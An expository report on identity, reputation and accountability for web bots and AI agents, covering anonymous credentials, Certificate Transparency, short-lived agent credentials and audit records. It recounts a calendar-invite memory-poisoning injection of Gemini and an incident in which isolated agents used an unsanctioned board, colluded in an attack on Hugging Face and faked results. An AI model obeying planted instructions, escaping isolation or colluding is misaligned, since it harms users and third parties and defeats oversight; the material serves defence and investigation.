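They also list drawbacks. Two bots that visit different sites can pool their credentials to exceed their limits, and where registration is cheap, one operator can register many times. Sites find it harder to notice patterns such as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. The attester becomes responsible for each bot's reputation, since no site can build one from its own observations.

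In a July revision, Rescorla and Barnes replaced ARC with MoLE's credit tokens. A site could then stop an unnamed bot for the rest of a period by withholding its credit, although the draft still rules out lists and audits. They also found a possible flaw in MoLE, whose version of the one-per-period number seems to leave out the moderator's identity. A bot that used one endorsement with two moderators would therefore show the same number to both. Both versions carry a warning that the design has had no significant security analysis.

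### Requests that name the operator

Web Bot Auth, another proposal under discussion at the IETF, instead uses an identifier that is the same for every site and can last as long as the operator keeps its domain name. The operator publishes a public key under that domain and signs its agents' requests with the matching private key. The receiving site looks up the key and checks the signature.

Sites can therefore allow one operator and block another, share information about an operator with each other, and count its requests over months, all of which anonymous authentication prevents. Any sanction applies to the operator, and a block also affects all of its customers.

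In the example, a signature proves that the million requests came from the platform but doesn't identify the abuser among its 10,000 users. Cloudflare supports Web Bot Auth for naming platforms but rejects extending it to individual users because of the risk to their privacy. The two methods can work together. The hotel would know from the platform's signature whom to complain to, and could use a credit token to stop one customer without blocking the rest. If an operator has only one user, however, naming the operator also identifies the user.

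### Bans and scores for unnamed users

Credit tokens leave open how to penalize misconduct that a site discovers late and how to make a reputation outlast a single credential. Researchers have designed several systems that address these problems.

Nymble, which Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues described in full in 2011, lets a site such as Wikipedia block a user who arrives through Tor. One manager receives the user's internet address and issues a pseudonym. A second manager receives the pseudonym and issues tickets for a particular site, each valid for a short time such as five minutes. If the user vandalises a page, the site sends the ticket to the second manager and gets back a seed from which it can calculate that user's later tickets but, as with the cars' seeds, not the earlier ones.

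The ban lasts until the end of a longer period, such as a day, when everyone gets new tickets. The two managers could identify users by combining their records. Nymble also counts people by their internet addresses, which would fail for thousands of agents in one data centre, so the first manager would have to check accounts at the AI platform instead.

BLAC, a 2007 design by Tsang, Au and colleagues, lets a site ban anonymous users without a manager who can unmask them. An authority enrols each user once, and the user's software keeps a secret x. At each login, the software gives the site a ticket containing a random number s and a value t that it calculates from s and x. To ban someone, the site puts the ticket from the offending session on a public list. At every login, users prove in zero knowledge that none of the tickets on the list was made with their x.

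A hotel could use this method to ban an agent a week after a no-show. The ban lasts as long as the ticket stays on the list, provided the user cannot enrol again. But the work grows with the number of bans. If the list contains 1,000 tickets, each login requires 1,000 of these proofs.

AnonRep, which Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues presented in 2016, supports reputation scores as well as bans. A group of servers stores everyone's score in encrypted form. At the start of each round, the servers take turns shuffling the list and give each user a new pseudonym that carries the old score. Other users vote on what the pseudonyms post. The servers then add the votes to the encrypted scores and run the shuffle backwards, so each score returns to its owner. Nobody can follow a user from one round to the next as long as at least one server is honest.

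Producing an anonymous vote took less than ten seconds in a group of 10,000 users. However, the servers have to process the whole group in every round. An unusual score can also identify its owner. If only one user has a score of 812, that user is easy to recognise under any pseudonym, so it is safer for users to prove only that their score is above some threshold.

In zk-promises, a 2024 design by Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, users store their own records and prove that they followed the rules for updating them. With each action, the user's software gives the site a one-time "callback". If the site later finds misconduct, it uses the callback to post a penalty on a public board. Before the user can act again, the software must prove that it checked the board recently, for instance within the past 24 hours, and applied any penalty.

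The hotel could therefore lower the score of an agent whose guest never arrived, without knowing which agent it was. The penalty might not take effect for up to a day. The agent's user could also abandon the record and start another, so new records have to be scarce or begin with little trust, as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers do.

| Scheme | Whom users must trust with their privacy | How long a ban can last | Main limit |
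|---|---|---|---|
| Nymble | Two managers not to combine their records | The rest of the day or other set period | A site can link visits within each short interval |
| BLAC | Nobody | As long as the ticket stays on the list | Each login takes longer as the list grows |
| AnonRep | At least one of several servers | As long as the servers keep the score | Every round involves all users |
| zk-promises | Nobody | As long as the site's rules provide | Penalties can take a day to arrive |

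A reputation can so outlast any name other people see, and in all four schemes sanctions apply to the enrolled user. But a score is less informative than a history. A hotel could learn that an agent's score is above 50 without knowing whether its bad ratings came from rude messages or abandoned bookings, and an investigator could not reconstruct what the agent did across several sites.

### Who decides who gets a credential

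An issuer that many sites rely on can shut people out of all of them. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), which presents the MoLE design under an earlier name, objects to two systems that tie access to approved devices. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which the company abandoned in 2023, would have told sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor used, so sites could have admitted only browsers on an approved list. Apple's Private Access Tokens keep visits unlinkable but work only on devices whose software the manufacturer controls.

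Mozilla argues that a limit needs only something that an attacker can't cheaply get many of, so a phone number or a paid subscription would do as well as a certified chip. For example, many sites now block VPN users as a group, but a VPN provider could vouch for each of its subscribers. Since the moderator can't see who vouched for a visitor, it can't favour the owners of expensive phones.

Because the anchor is hidden, the moderator has to give every newcomer the same initial access. In practice, that is the access it would give users of its weakest anchor. The moderator also cannot easily tell which anchor is endorsing abusers. Mozilla proposes that users' software send encrypted reports that reveal only totals for each anchor, but the MoLE architecture draft still lists this part as unfinished. Until it works, Mozilla expects cautious sites to accept only a few well-known anchors, which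 could make those anchors new gatekeepers.

Moderators can also cheat. If a moderator adds invented anchors to its list, a user may seem hidden among the customers of 50 organisations when only one exists. A moderator could also show one user a unique list and later recognise that user by it. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to check that moderators show everyone the same list.

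Other pressures favour large companies. Rescorla and Barnes note that bots need a small number of credentials that most sites accept, and suggest that a company hosting many sites could act as its own anchor. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that moderators benefit from size, because one limit shared by many sites leaves an attacker less to exploit. Cloudflare is large and hosts many sites, and Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox are developing the protocol with it. The protocol's backers reply that each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors, so a newcomer needs nobody else's permission, though they can't guarantee that anyone will choose it.

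Mozilla expects visitors without an endorsement to be no worse off than today, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account. But it reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Once most visitors arrive with endorsements, sites will have good reason to make these alternatives harder, and people with few accounts or subscriptions will depend on them most.

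## Web certificates: short lifetimes and a permanent public log

A website can keep its domain name for decades, but it has to replace its certificate every few months, and from 2029 at least every 47 days. Browsers also require a public record of each certificate, mainly so that people can monitor the issuers, and this record remains after the certificate expires. Anyone can therefore look up the certificates issued for a site over the years, unlike with anonymous credentials, which hide the link between one use and the next.

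When a browser opens a secure page, the site sends it a certificate, which confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain such as hotel.example. Without this check, someone who controls the network could pose as the hotel and read the visitor's password. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, usually after checking only that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser has a list of authorities it trusts. Laurie (2014), in *Certificate Transparency*, put their number at several hundred and noted that any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. A break-in at even the least secure authority therefore endangers every site.

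### DigiNotar's missing records

This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the security company Fox-IT's investigation for the Dutch government, gives the dates. An intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the part with the certificate servers on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the damage.

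DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate that covered Google's sites. In August 2011 an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August, when somebody posted the certificate publicly.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not say how many more there were. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which the company generally kept on servers that the intruder controlled. Some serial numbers on those servers matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. A false certificate could also look almost identical to a genuine one, so nobody could rely on any certificate the servers had issued. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had also used DigiNotar's certificates, and Laurie reports that their removal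 stopped people from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically.

DigiNotar held the only full record of its certificates. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) points out that outsiders had no independent way to find out what an issuer had signed. Google could not have looked up whether someone held a certificate in its name.

One possible remedy was pinning, in which a browser accepts only the keys or issuers that a site has announced in advance. But a site that loses its key becomes unreachable until the pin expires. A short pin limits the outage but gives little protection against impostors.

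### A list that nobody can quietly edit

Google instead developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Issuers submit each new certificate to several logs, browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, and site owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. The difficulty is stopping a log's operator from deleting or altering an entry, without making everyone download the whole log to check.

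The logs solve this with a hash tree. A hash, the one-way calculation used in the car network, condenses any amount of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same string. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification of the system's second version, illustrate the tree with seven entries. If h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of seven certificates, the log combines them in pairs until one hash is left:

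| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Certificates | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇ |
| Pairs | A = H(h₁, h₂), B = H(h₃, h₄), C = H(h₅, h₆) |
| Larger groups | D = H(A, B), E = H(C, h₇) |
| Root | R = H(D, E) |

Changing any certificate changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes. Two kinds of proof make the log easy to check.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the fourth certificate, the operator supplies h₃, A and E. The checker hashes the certificate to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get B, combines A with B to get D, and combines D with E. If the result equals the published root, the certificate is in the log.

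A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday, so its root was H(D, C). The operator supplies D, C and h₇. The checker uses D and C to recalculate yesterday's root, then uses all three to recalculate today's, H(D, H(C, h₇)). If both match, the first six certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree. Each new level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 30 levels are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. With the usual 32-byte hashes, an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries is about 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would be 32 gigabytes. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

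### A promise to publish

Log operators keep copies of a log in several places and must synchronise them before publishing a new root. This usually takes minutes or hours but can take days if something fails. Issuers refused to wait that long before handing over a certificate, so the log server answers at once with a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. *A First Look at the CT Landscape* (Gustafsson, Overier and colleagues, 2017) found a 24-hour limit at all ten public logs then submitted to Chrome. The issuer usually puts the timestamp inside the certificate, where the browser can check it without contacting the log.

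Someone still has to check whether the operators keep their promises. Auditors request the two kinds of proof. Monitors read every new entry and look for certificates that should not exist, such as one for hotel.example that the hotel never requested.

A dishonest operator could show browsers one version of a log and site owners another. Laurie argued in 2014 that nobody would need to trust the logs, because browsers and websites could compare the roots they had seen. But the specification he later co-wrote states that a log's operator can evade its checks by showing different versions to different people, and that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs. Under Chrome's 2018 policy, one had to come from Google and one from another operator, so an attacker would have needed help from both operators.

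At least one log has shown inconsistent versions by accident. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a log run by the company Venafi did so in February 2017 after a failure at Amazon's data centres. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the inconsistency, and Chrome disqualified the log. Google also permanently closed its own log, Aviator, to new entries after it missed the 24-hour deadline by 2.2 hours in 2016.

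### A certificate that lasted one day

On 14 September 2015, employees of Symantec, a prominent American issuer, created a pre-certificate for google.com without Google's permission while testing their systems. A pre-certificate is the version that an issuer sends to the logs before it issues the final certificate. This one was of a type that requires extra checks on the applicant's legal identity, and Chrome had required logging for that type since January.

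Google found the entry in two logs, one of its own and one run by another issuer, DigiCert. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery four days after the test, in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. The certificate was valid for only one day, and they had no reason to believe it had put users at risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the discovery the first reported case in which the logs had exposed a wrongly issued certificate (EFF, 2015). Without a log, the certificate would probably have expired before anyone outside Symantec saw it.

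Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates covering five organisations. Sleevi (2015) reports in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more with a few minutes' work in the logs. In a second audit, Symantec found 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google therefore required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, well before it required the same of other issuers.

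In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list pointed out more suspicious certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in spring 2018 and began rejecting the rest of those from Symantec's old systems that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

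Symantec's customers had done nothing wrong but had to replace their certificates. Google gave them more than a year, and they kept their domain names because those did not depend on the issuer. DigiNotar's customers had to find new certificates in a hurry. When browser makers punish an issuer, they do less harm to innocent sites if those sites can change issuers easily.

### Making everyone use the logs

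Chrome extended the requirement to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018 and that summer began blocking those that did not comply. Apple followed with the same requirement for certificates issued after 15 October, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, used data from Chrome to measure how many websites the requirement broke.

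In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general rule, 63.2% of secure connections already met Chrome's logging policy. Compliance was lower among less popular sites. Of the sites with valid certificates, 54% of those in a list of the 10,000 most visited complied, compared with 36% of those in a list of almost two million. By the start of September, the new rule covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of these complied. Connections that failed to comply accounted for 3.4% of the certificate errors users saw when they tried to open a page.

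The researchers attribute this mainly to how few organisations had to act. An issuer could add timestamps to its certificates without any effort from its customers. Cloudflare, which logged the certificates it obtained for its customers' sites, served 42.4% of the complying sites among the top 10,000. But the system also depended on only a few logs. If Chrome had disqualified one particular pair of logs in February 2018, 458 of those complying sites, or 12%, would have needed new certificates or other timestamps.

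Chrome users clicked through 49% of the warnings about logging, compared with 28.2% of all certificate errors that they could bypass. Some wrote in a help forum that they had switched to another browser. At the ten sites that caused the most errors that week, the issuers had simply not added timestamps, so ignoring the warning may often have been harmless, but the same habit would let a real attacker through.

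### Twelve entries that nobody read

Unauthorised certificates can also sit in a public log for months without anyone noticing. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, created twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's domain name lookup service. All twelve were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders.

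Cloudflare runs a log and offers customers a monitoring service. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It also had too many names and certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not turned alerts on for all its domains. Outsiders sent two reports through its bug-reporting programme, but employees misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list finally reached the right team.

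Fina said that it had made the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Detection was partly luck, because most programs that use such lookup services accept certificates that are not in any log. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so Fina could vouch for any address to Windows users even though almost nobody used it. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina's main issuing system, less than 0.00002% of the total.

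### Expiry in place of revocation

Three of Fina's twelve certificates, issued in May, July and August 2025, were still usable at the start of September because nobody had revoked them. A log entry has no effect on the certificate. The site's owner has to ask the issuer to revoke it, the issuer has to do so, and browsers have to receive the revocation information.

Each of these steps can fail, as the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers set common rules, explains in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Issuers must revoke some certificates within 24 hours but do not always do so. A browser that checks the status of every certificate on a complicated page may have to send dozens of queries. If the answers are slow, it must either keep the visitor waiting or give up. The issuer can also learn from the queries which sites somebody visits. Fox-IT used such queries, which came from 298,140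 internet addresses, to estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims.

To enforce an expiry date, a browser needs only a clock. The Forum therefore voted to shorten the longest permitted lifetime in steps. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained, and none voted against. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, is moving faster, as Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* and DigiCert's summary of the industry schedule show:

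| From | Industry limit | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days, also its maximum |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has also offered certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as a reason. Someone who steals the key to a 90-day certificate may be able to use it for almost 90 days, even if the issuer revokes the certificate, because many browsers and other programs never learn of the revocation.

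The DigiNotar case illustrates the potential benefit. The intruder's last known connection from inside the company's network was on 22 July. A 160-hour certificate made that day would have expired by 29 July, before the large attack in August. This assumes that browsers would have rejected any certificate with a longer lifetime, and that the intruder could not have come back to make more.

Short lifetimes also keep certificates accurate. If a hotel sells its domain, it may still hold a valid certificate for the domain, and the issuer may never hear of the sale. At each renewal, the issuer can check who controls the domain now. The Forum is therefore reducing how long issuers may rely on an earlier check, from 398 days to 10.

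### What frequent renewal costs

Let's Encrypt advises sites to renew about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime. If each certificate goes into two logs, the minimum that browsers require, one site creates the following numbers each year:

| Lifetime | Time between renewals | Certificates per year | Log entries per year | Time left if a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 6 | 12 | 30 days |
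| 45 days | 30 days | 12 | 24 | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 107 hours | 82 | 164 | 53 hours |

If a million sites switched from 90-day certificates to 160-hour ones, they would need about 82 million certificates a year instead of 6 million. Proofs would hardly grow, since a log with 13.5 times as many entries needs about four more hashes per proof, or 128 bytes. But the logs would have to store all the entries, and monitors would have to read them. Feisty Duck's security newsletter reported that three logs malfunctioned and had to shut down in one month of 2025, before six-day certificates were generally available.

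Shorter lifetimes also make sites depend more on the issuer. If an outage stopped renewals for three days, a site with a 160-hour certificate could go offline, while one with a 90-day certificate would have a month to recover. The 160-hour certificates are therefore optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, notes that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Credentials that expired after a single agent task would have to be renewed automatically.

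### Holding the issuer to account

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it does not stop a dishonest website from holding a certificate. A site that takes deposits for rooms that don't exist can renew its certificate as easily as an honest hotel, because it does control its domain. The log will show that a trusted issuer granted each certificate properly, but it does not record complaints, payments or cancelled bookings.

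The sanction in this system falls on issuers, and the record of certificates shows how they have behaved. There are few issuers, they expect to stay in business for years, and they earn nothing from certificates that browsers reject. An issuer can't discard a bad name and return the next day, because browser makers must first agree to trust the new one. Anyone can register another domain, so issuers are much closer than websites to Friedman and Resnick's players with fixed names.

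Browser makers have also stopped trusting issuers other than Symantec. They dropped WoSign, a Chinese issuer, after the logs revealed that it had backdated certificates, which can make a certificate appear to predate a new restriction. In 2019 they removed the French issuer Certinomis for wrongly issuing certificates. In each case the log supplied evidence, and browser makers decided how to respond. Issuers would have much less reason to follow the rules if there were a log but no such gatekeeper.

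AI agents could work the same way. An operator would keep a lasting name, its agents would change keys often, and a public log would show which issuer had approved each key. Some public registers of agents use such a log. If an issuer gave a stranger a credential in the operator's name, the operator could find it in the log even after the credential expired. But if the operator's own agent booked twelve rooms by mistake, the log would show only that the agent had a valid credential, so the hotel would need a separate record of what the agent did.

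### Names that the log exposes

Anyone can search the logs, and a site must have its certificate logged if it wants browsers to accept it. Companies often give internal systems names under the company's domain. If a hotel chain obtained a certificate for merger-talks.hotel.example, competitors could learn of the talks from the log. The entry would remain visible after the talks ended, for as long as anybody kept a copy.

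Some organisations wanted to log certificates with part of the name removed. Symantec offered such an option for private systems, but several large public websites chose it by accident in 2016, and Chrome rejected their certificates. Stark and colleagues point out that hiding names also defeats the log's purpose, because a domain's owner can't search for a false certificate whose name is hidden. They add that internal names can leak anyway, for example through the queries computers send to look up an address. A company can keep individual names out of the log by obtaining one wildcard certificate for all names under its domain, but anyone who steals the certificate's key can impersonate all of those systems.

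The logs do not record a site's visitors, although a browser that asked a log for an inclusion proof would reveal which site its user was visiting. Frequent renewal exposes the site's operator a little more, because 82 entries a year can show when a server was in use to within a few days, while six show it only roughly.

This hardly matters for a company's public website. But if an agent works for one traveller, a public entry for every new credential would show when the traveller was using it, and entries that named the airline or clinic would also show the purpose. A log could list only the operator's name, which would hide its customers from one another and the public. But then travellers could not search the log for credentials falsely obtained in their names, and would have to rely on the operator to look.

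## A fresh credential for every task

A website renews its certificate every few weeks or months, but an AI agent may need a credential for only a few minutes. *From Persistent to Ephemeral* (Hurst, 2025) proposes that an agent receive a new credential at the start of each task and lose it at the end. Many companies instead give agents API keys, secret strings that a program shows to a service to get access, and an agent may use the same key for years. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of identity specialists, calls unchanging shared credentials an "anti-pattern".

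### From start to expiry

Suppose Alice asks her company's agent to sign an invoice. In Hurst's system, the agent gets its credential in five steps:

1. The agent starts and finds out what evidence its platform can supply about it.
2. It collects an attestation, a signed statement from a secure chip or a cloud provider about which code is running and in what environment. It adds its own claims, such as whom it works for, which model it uses and what it may do. The attestation includes a hash of these claims, so nobody can change them later without detection.
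3. An issuing server checks the signatures.
4. The server compares the claims with the company's rules. In Hurst's example, an agent that works for Alice and runs on a particular Claude model may sign documents and read her calendar for 30 minutes.
5. The server issues a credential with those permissions, which expires with the task.

The orchestrator, the program that starts the agents, keeps Alice's logins for services such as GitHub and Slack. It checks the agent's credential and adds the right login to each request, much as a browser adds a cookie. The agent never sees the login.

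An attestation is better evidence of what code ran than of whom it ran for. The hash proves that nobody altered the claim about Alice after the chip signed it, but it doesn't prove that she asked for anything, so someone has to keep a separate record of her login or approval.

A new credential for each task doesn't make the tasks unlinkable either. The identifier in Hurst's example contains the company's name, Alice's name and a session number, so any two services that see it can tell they both dealt with Alice's agents. Hurst's aim is security, but an issuer that also wanted privacy could use a random string and keep Alice's name in its own records.

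### Stolen keys, growing permissions and poisoned memory

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires, which may be long after the agent has finished. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, uses the example of agents that finish their tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute credentials. For 1,000 such tasks, the unnecessary exposure adds up as follows:

| Credential lasts | Left over after each task | Total for 1,000 tasks |
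|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 467 hours |
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 217 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 hours |
| Until the task ends | None | None |

Artis calculates that if 100 agents each complete 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, their credentials stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours after the tasks end. That total is too high, because an agent doing one task at a time can complete only 720 such tasks a day, but each credential does outlast its task by 13 minutes. Hurst's 30-minute credential would outlast the task by even more, unless the orchestrator cancels it when the task ends, as Hurst intends.

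Artis recommends that credentials last five minutes by default, with a limited number of renewals for longer tasks. Each credential works only with a private key that the agent holds. Someone who copies the credential from a log can't use it without the key, but an attacker who controls the running agent can use both.

Agents can also accumulate permissions. If a company adds permissions to the same key for every new job, an agent that began by reading calendars may end up able to delete databases. Under Hurst's proposal, each task starts with only the permissions it needs. In Artis's version, renewal gives an agent more time but never more permissions, and an agent can give a subagent only permissions it already has.

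It is hard to know in advance what a task needs. Artis argues that nobody can predict which route an agent will take, yet the orchestrator still has to request permissions when it starts the agent. If it requests too few, the agent has to stop and ask for more. If it requests many to avoid interruptions, the agent may again hold permissions it doesn't need, although for minutes instead of years. Narrow permissions also don't prevent every mistake. An agent with permission to book a hotel room may book twelve rooms by mistake, even if the permission expires after half an hour.

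Hurst's third concern is memory. Researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant for a summary of the day, the assistant stored the instructions. It switched on devices in the user's home when the user later thanked it in an unrelated conversation.

A fresh credential doesn't erase such instructions. If the platform copies the old memory into a new instance, the instance can still follow them, even with a valid credential. But if the new task is to summarise a document, its credential won't allow the agent to operate the lights. The platform must also keep the memory of one task out of the next, which Hurst calls session isolation. This makes the assistant less convenient, because it also forgets useful details such as which seat the traveller prefers.

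### Reconstructing a request a month later

Once the credential has expired, any investigation depends on stored records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

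A draft design from September uses four kinds of record. Interaction records show what the user asked for and approved, and delegation records show what authority one party gave another. Authorization records list each change in what an agent may do, for instance after the user approves a higher price. Action records describe what took effect at a service. All four contain the same trace identifier, a code the participants pass along with the request, and each record refers to the event before it.

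An investigator can start with the airline's record of the ticket and work backwards. If the agency's agent authorised only an economy fare, the airline's agent made the mistake. If the agency's agent authorised business class after the traveller's agent had asked for economy, the agency is to blame.

A trace identifier connects the records of one request, but not one request with the next. Suppose a traveller's agent used 1,000 credentials in May, and several hotels complain in June. To connect all 1,000 to one agent, operator and user, an investigator would need these records:

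| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received, with the credential and trace identifier | Hotels and other services | An act to a credential |
| Each credential's number, public key, and times of issue and expiry | Issuer | A credential to an instance |
| The agent's registration and a list of its instances | Operator | An instance to a lasting agent and its operator |
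| The user's login and the authority the user gave | Orchestrator | An instance to a user |
| Instructions, approvals and changes in permission | Operator | An act to what the user wanted and allowed |
| The issuer's old public keys | Issuer | A credential to the issuer that signed it |

The links take up little space. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record is about half a kilobyte, so five such records for each of 1,000 tasks would take up 2.5 megabytes. Full conversations would take up more, and they are the records a user would least want a stranger to read.

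### Missing, private and deleted records

Without the issuer's entries, the hotels have 1,000 valid credentials and can't tell whether they came from one agent or 1,000. They can prove that the issuer approved each credential, so they can complain to the issuer or refuse all its agents, but they can't single out the faulty agent.

If the entries exist but are private, the operator can find the pattern, but the hotels have to ask for it. If the entries have been deleted, even an honest operator may be unable to answer. *No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 2)*, an article on company identity systems, suggests that some organisations keep records only for a set number of months, or only for the most recent instances. With a limit of 500 instances, half of the agent's tasks in May would be gone from the list by the end of the month.

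A log that survives may still not record what the user asked for. Artis's design records every operation on a credential in a tamper-evident log, but it stores only hashes of prompts and outputs, to protect users. Such a log could show when the agency's agent received its authority, but not whether the traveller had asked for economy. If the traveller has kept the conversation, the stored hash can prove that nobody has edited it since.

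Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to store the records of what an agent did, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account. The service would also enter the important records in a transparency log, similar to the logs for web certificates. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the organisations involved all collude.

### Telling 1,200 agents apart

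Investigators faced many of these problems after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research worked out which agents had done what.

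The agents had chosen their own names. One picked a name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task, but both names began with "PHASEONE", and the investigators at first thought this referred to a stage of a project. By the end of 13 July, agents had published keys under 19 names so that others could check their signatures. They had signed 429 messages with these keys, out of more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote a message, but the investigators still had to find out which running agent held the key.

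They did so by matching the board against about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 and the probable author of six more. In two cases, the agent's working environment had reset and the action was missing from its transcript. The same agent wrote both messages, and it did not remember sending them when it later came across them.

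The result depended on how many transcripts OpenAI supplied. With an earlier set of about 285, METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some were duplicates.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent had seen a clock and spacing the steps between them evenly. When it tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

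Some records were also unreliable. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and over 7% contained results that agents had faked, apparently in small tests. METR had AI agents do most of the analysis because there was so much material, and it caught them making mistakes.

A credential for each instance would have made some of this work easier, because investigators could have looked up the author of any signed request. But the agents were using a channel nobody had intended for messages, so they would not have needed to show a credential there. Outsiders would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the list of instances.

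### A registered agent with disposable instances

Companies can keep short-lived credentials and still recognise an agent if they give it a lasting registration that covers all its instances. *No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 2)* compares the registered agent to an employee's account and each instance to one login session. If the employee logs in twice, the company doesn't create a second account, but it can still tell the two sessions apart.

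The registration lists the owner, the purpose and the permissions the agent may receive. It can last as long as the agent is in service, while each instance gets a credential for one task. Under the article's proposal, software that runs both as a public chatbot and as a helper on the company's internal network would need two registrations, because the risks differ.

With both identities, a company can choose how widely to apply a sanction. It can stop one instance that behaves strangely, or suspend the registered agent so that no new instance gets a credential. Artis's pattern also lets the company cancel, within 30 seconds, all credentials for one task, or for an agent and every subagent it passed authority to. The operator bears the loss when its agent stops working. If a user's instructions caused the problem, the operator can close that user's account and keep the agent running for everyone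 else.

The registration helps only if each instance's records refer to it. According to the article, agents that work only inside a system may share an identity, but this makes them harder to investigate and to stop individually.

### What the IETF means by a client

Engineers at the IETF are trying to fit both identities into existing standards. One IETF group works on workload identity, or how running programs are identified to one another. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), speakers there argued in June 2026 that agents are workloads too, and that engineers have to settle identity before permissions. The group was also working on a credential that ties a program's identity to a key, and hoped to finish it before the November meeting, according to IETF minutes from July.

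Another group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. OAuth calls the program a client and gives it a client identifier. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) explains that developers were originally expected to register their software with each service in advance. That is impractical when thousands of programs may want to connect to thousands of services.

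A program can instead register itself when it first contacts a service. It sends a name and a logo and receives an identifier. Anyone can send any name, so the service has no reliable link to the developer. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes using a web address as the identifier. The service fetches a description of the software from that address, and the domain's owner vouches for it.

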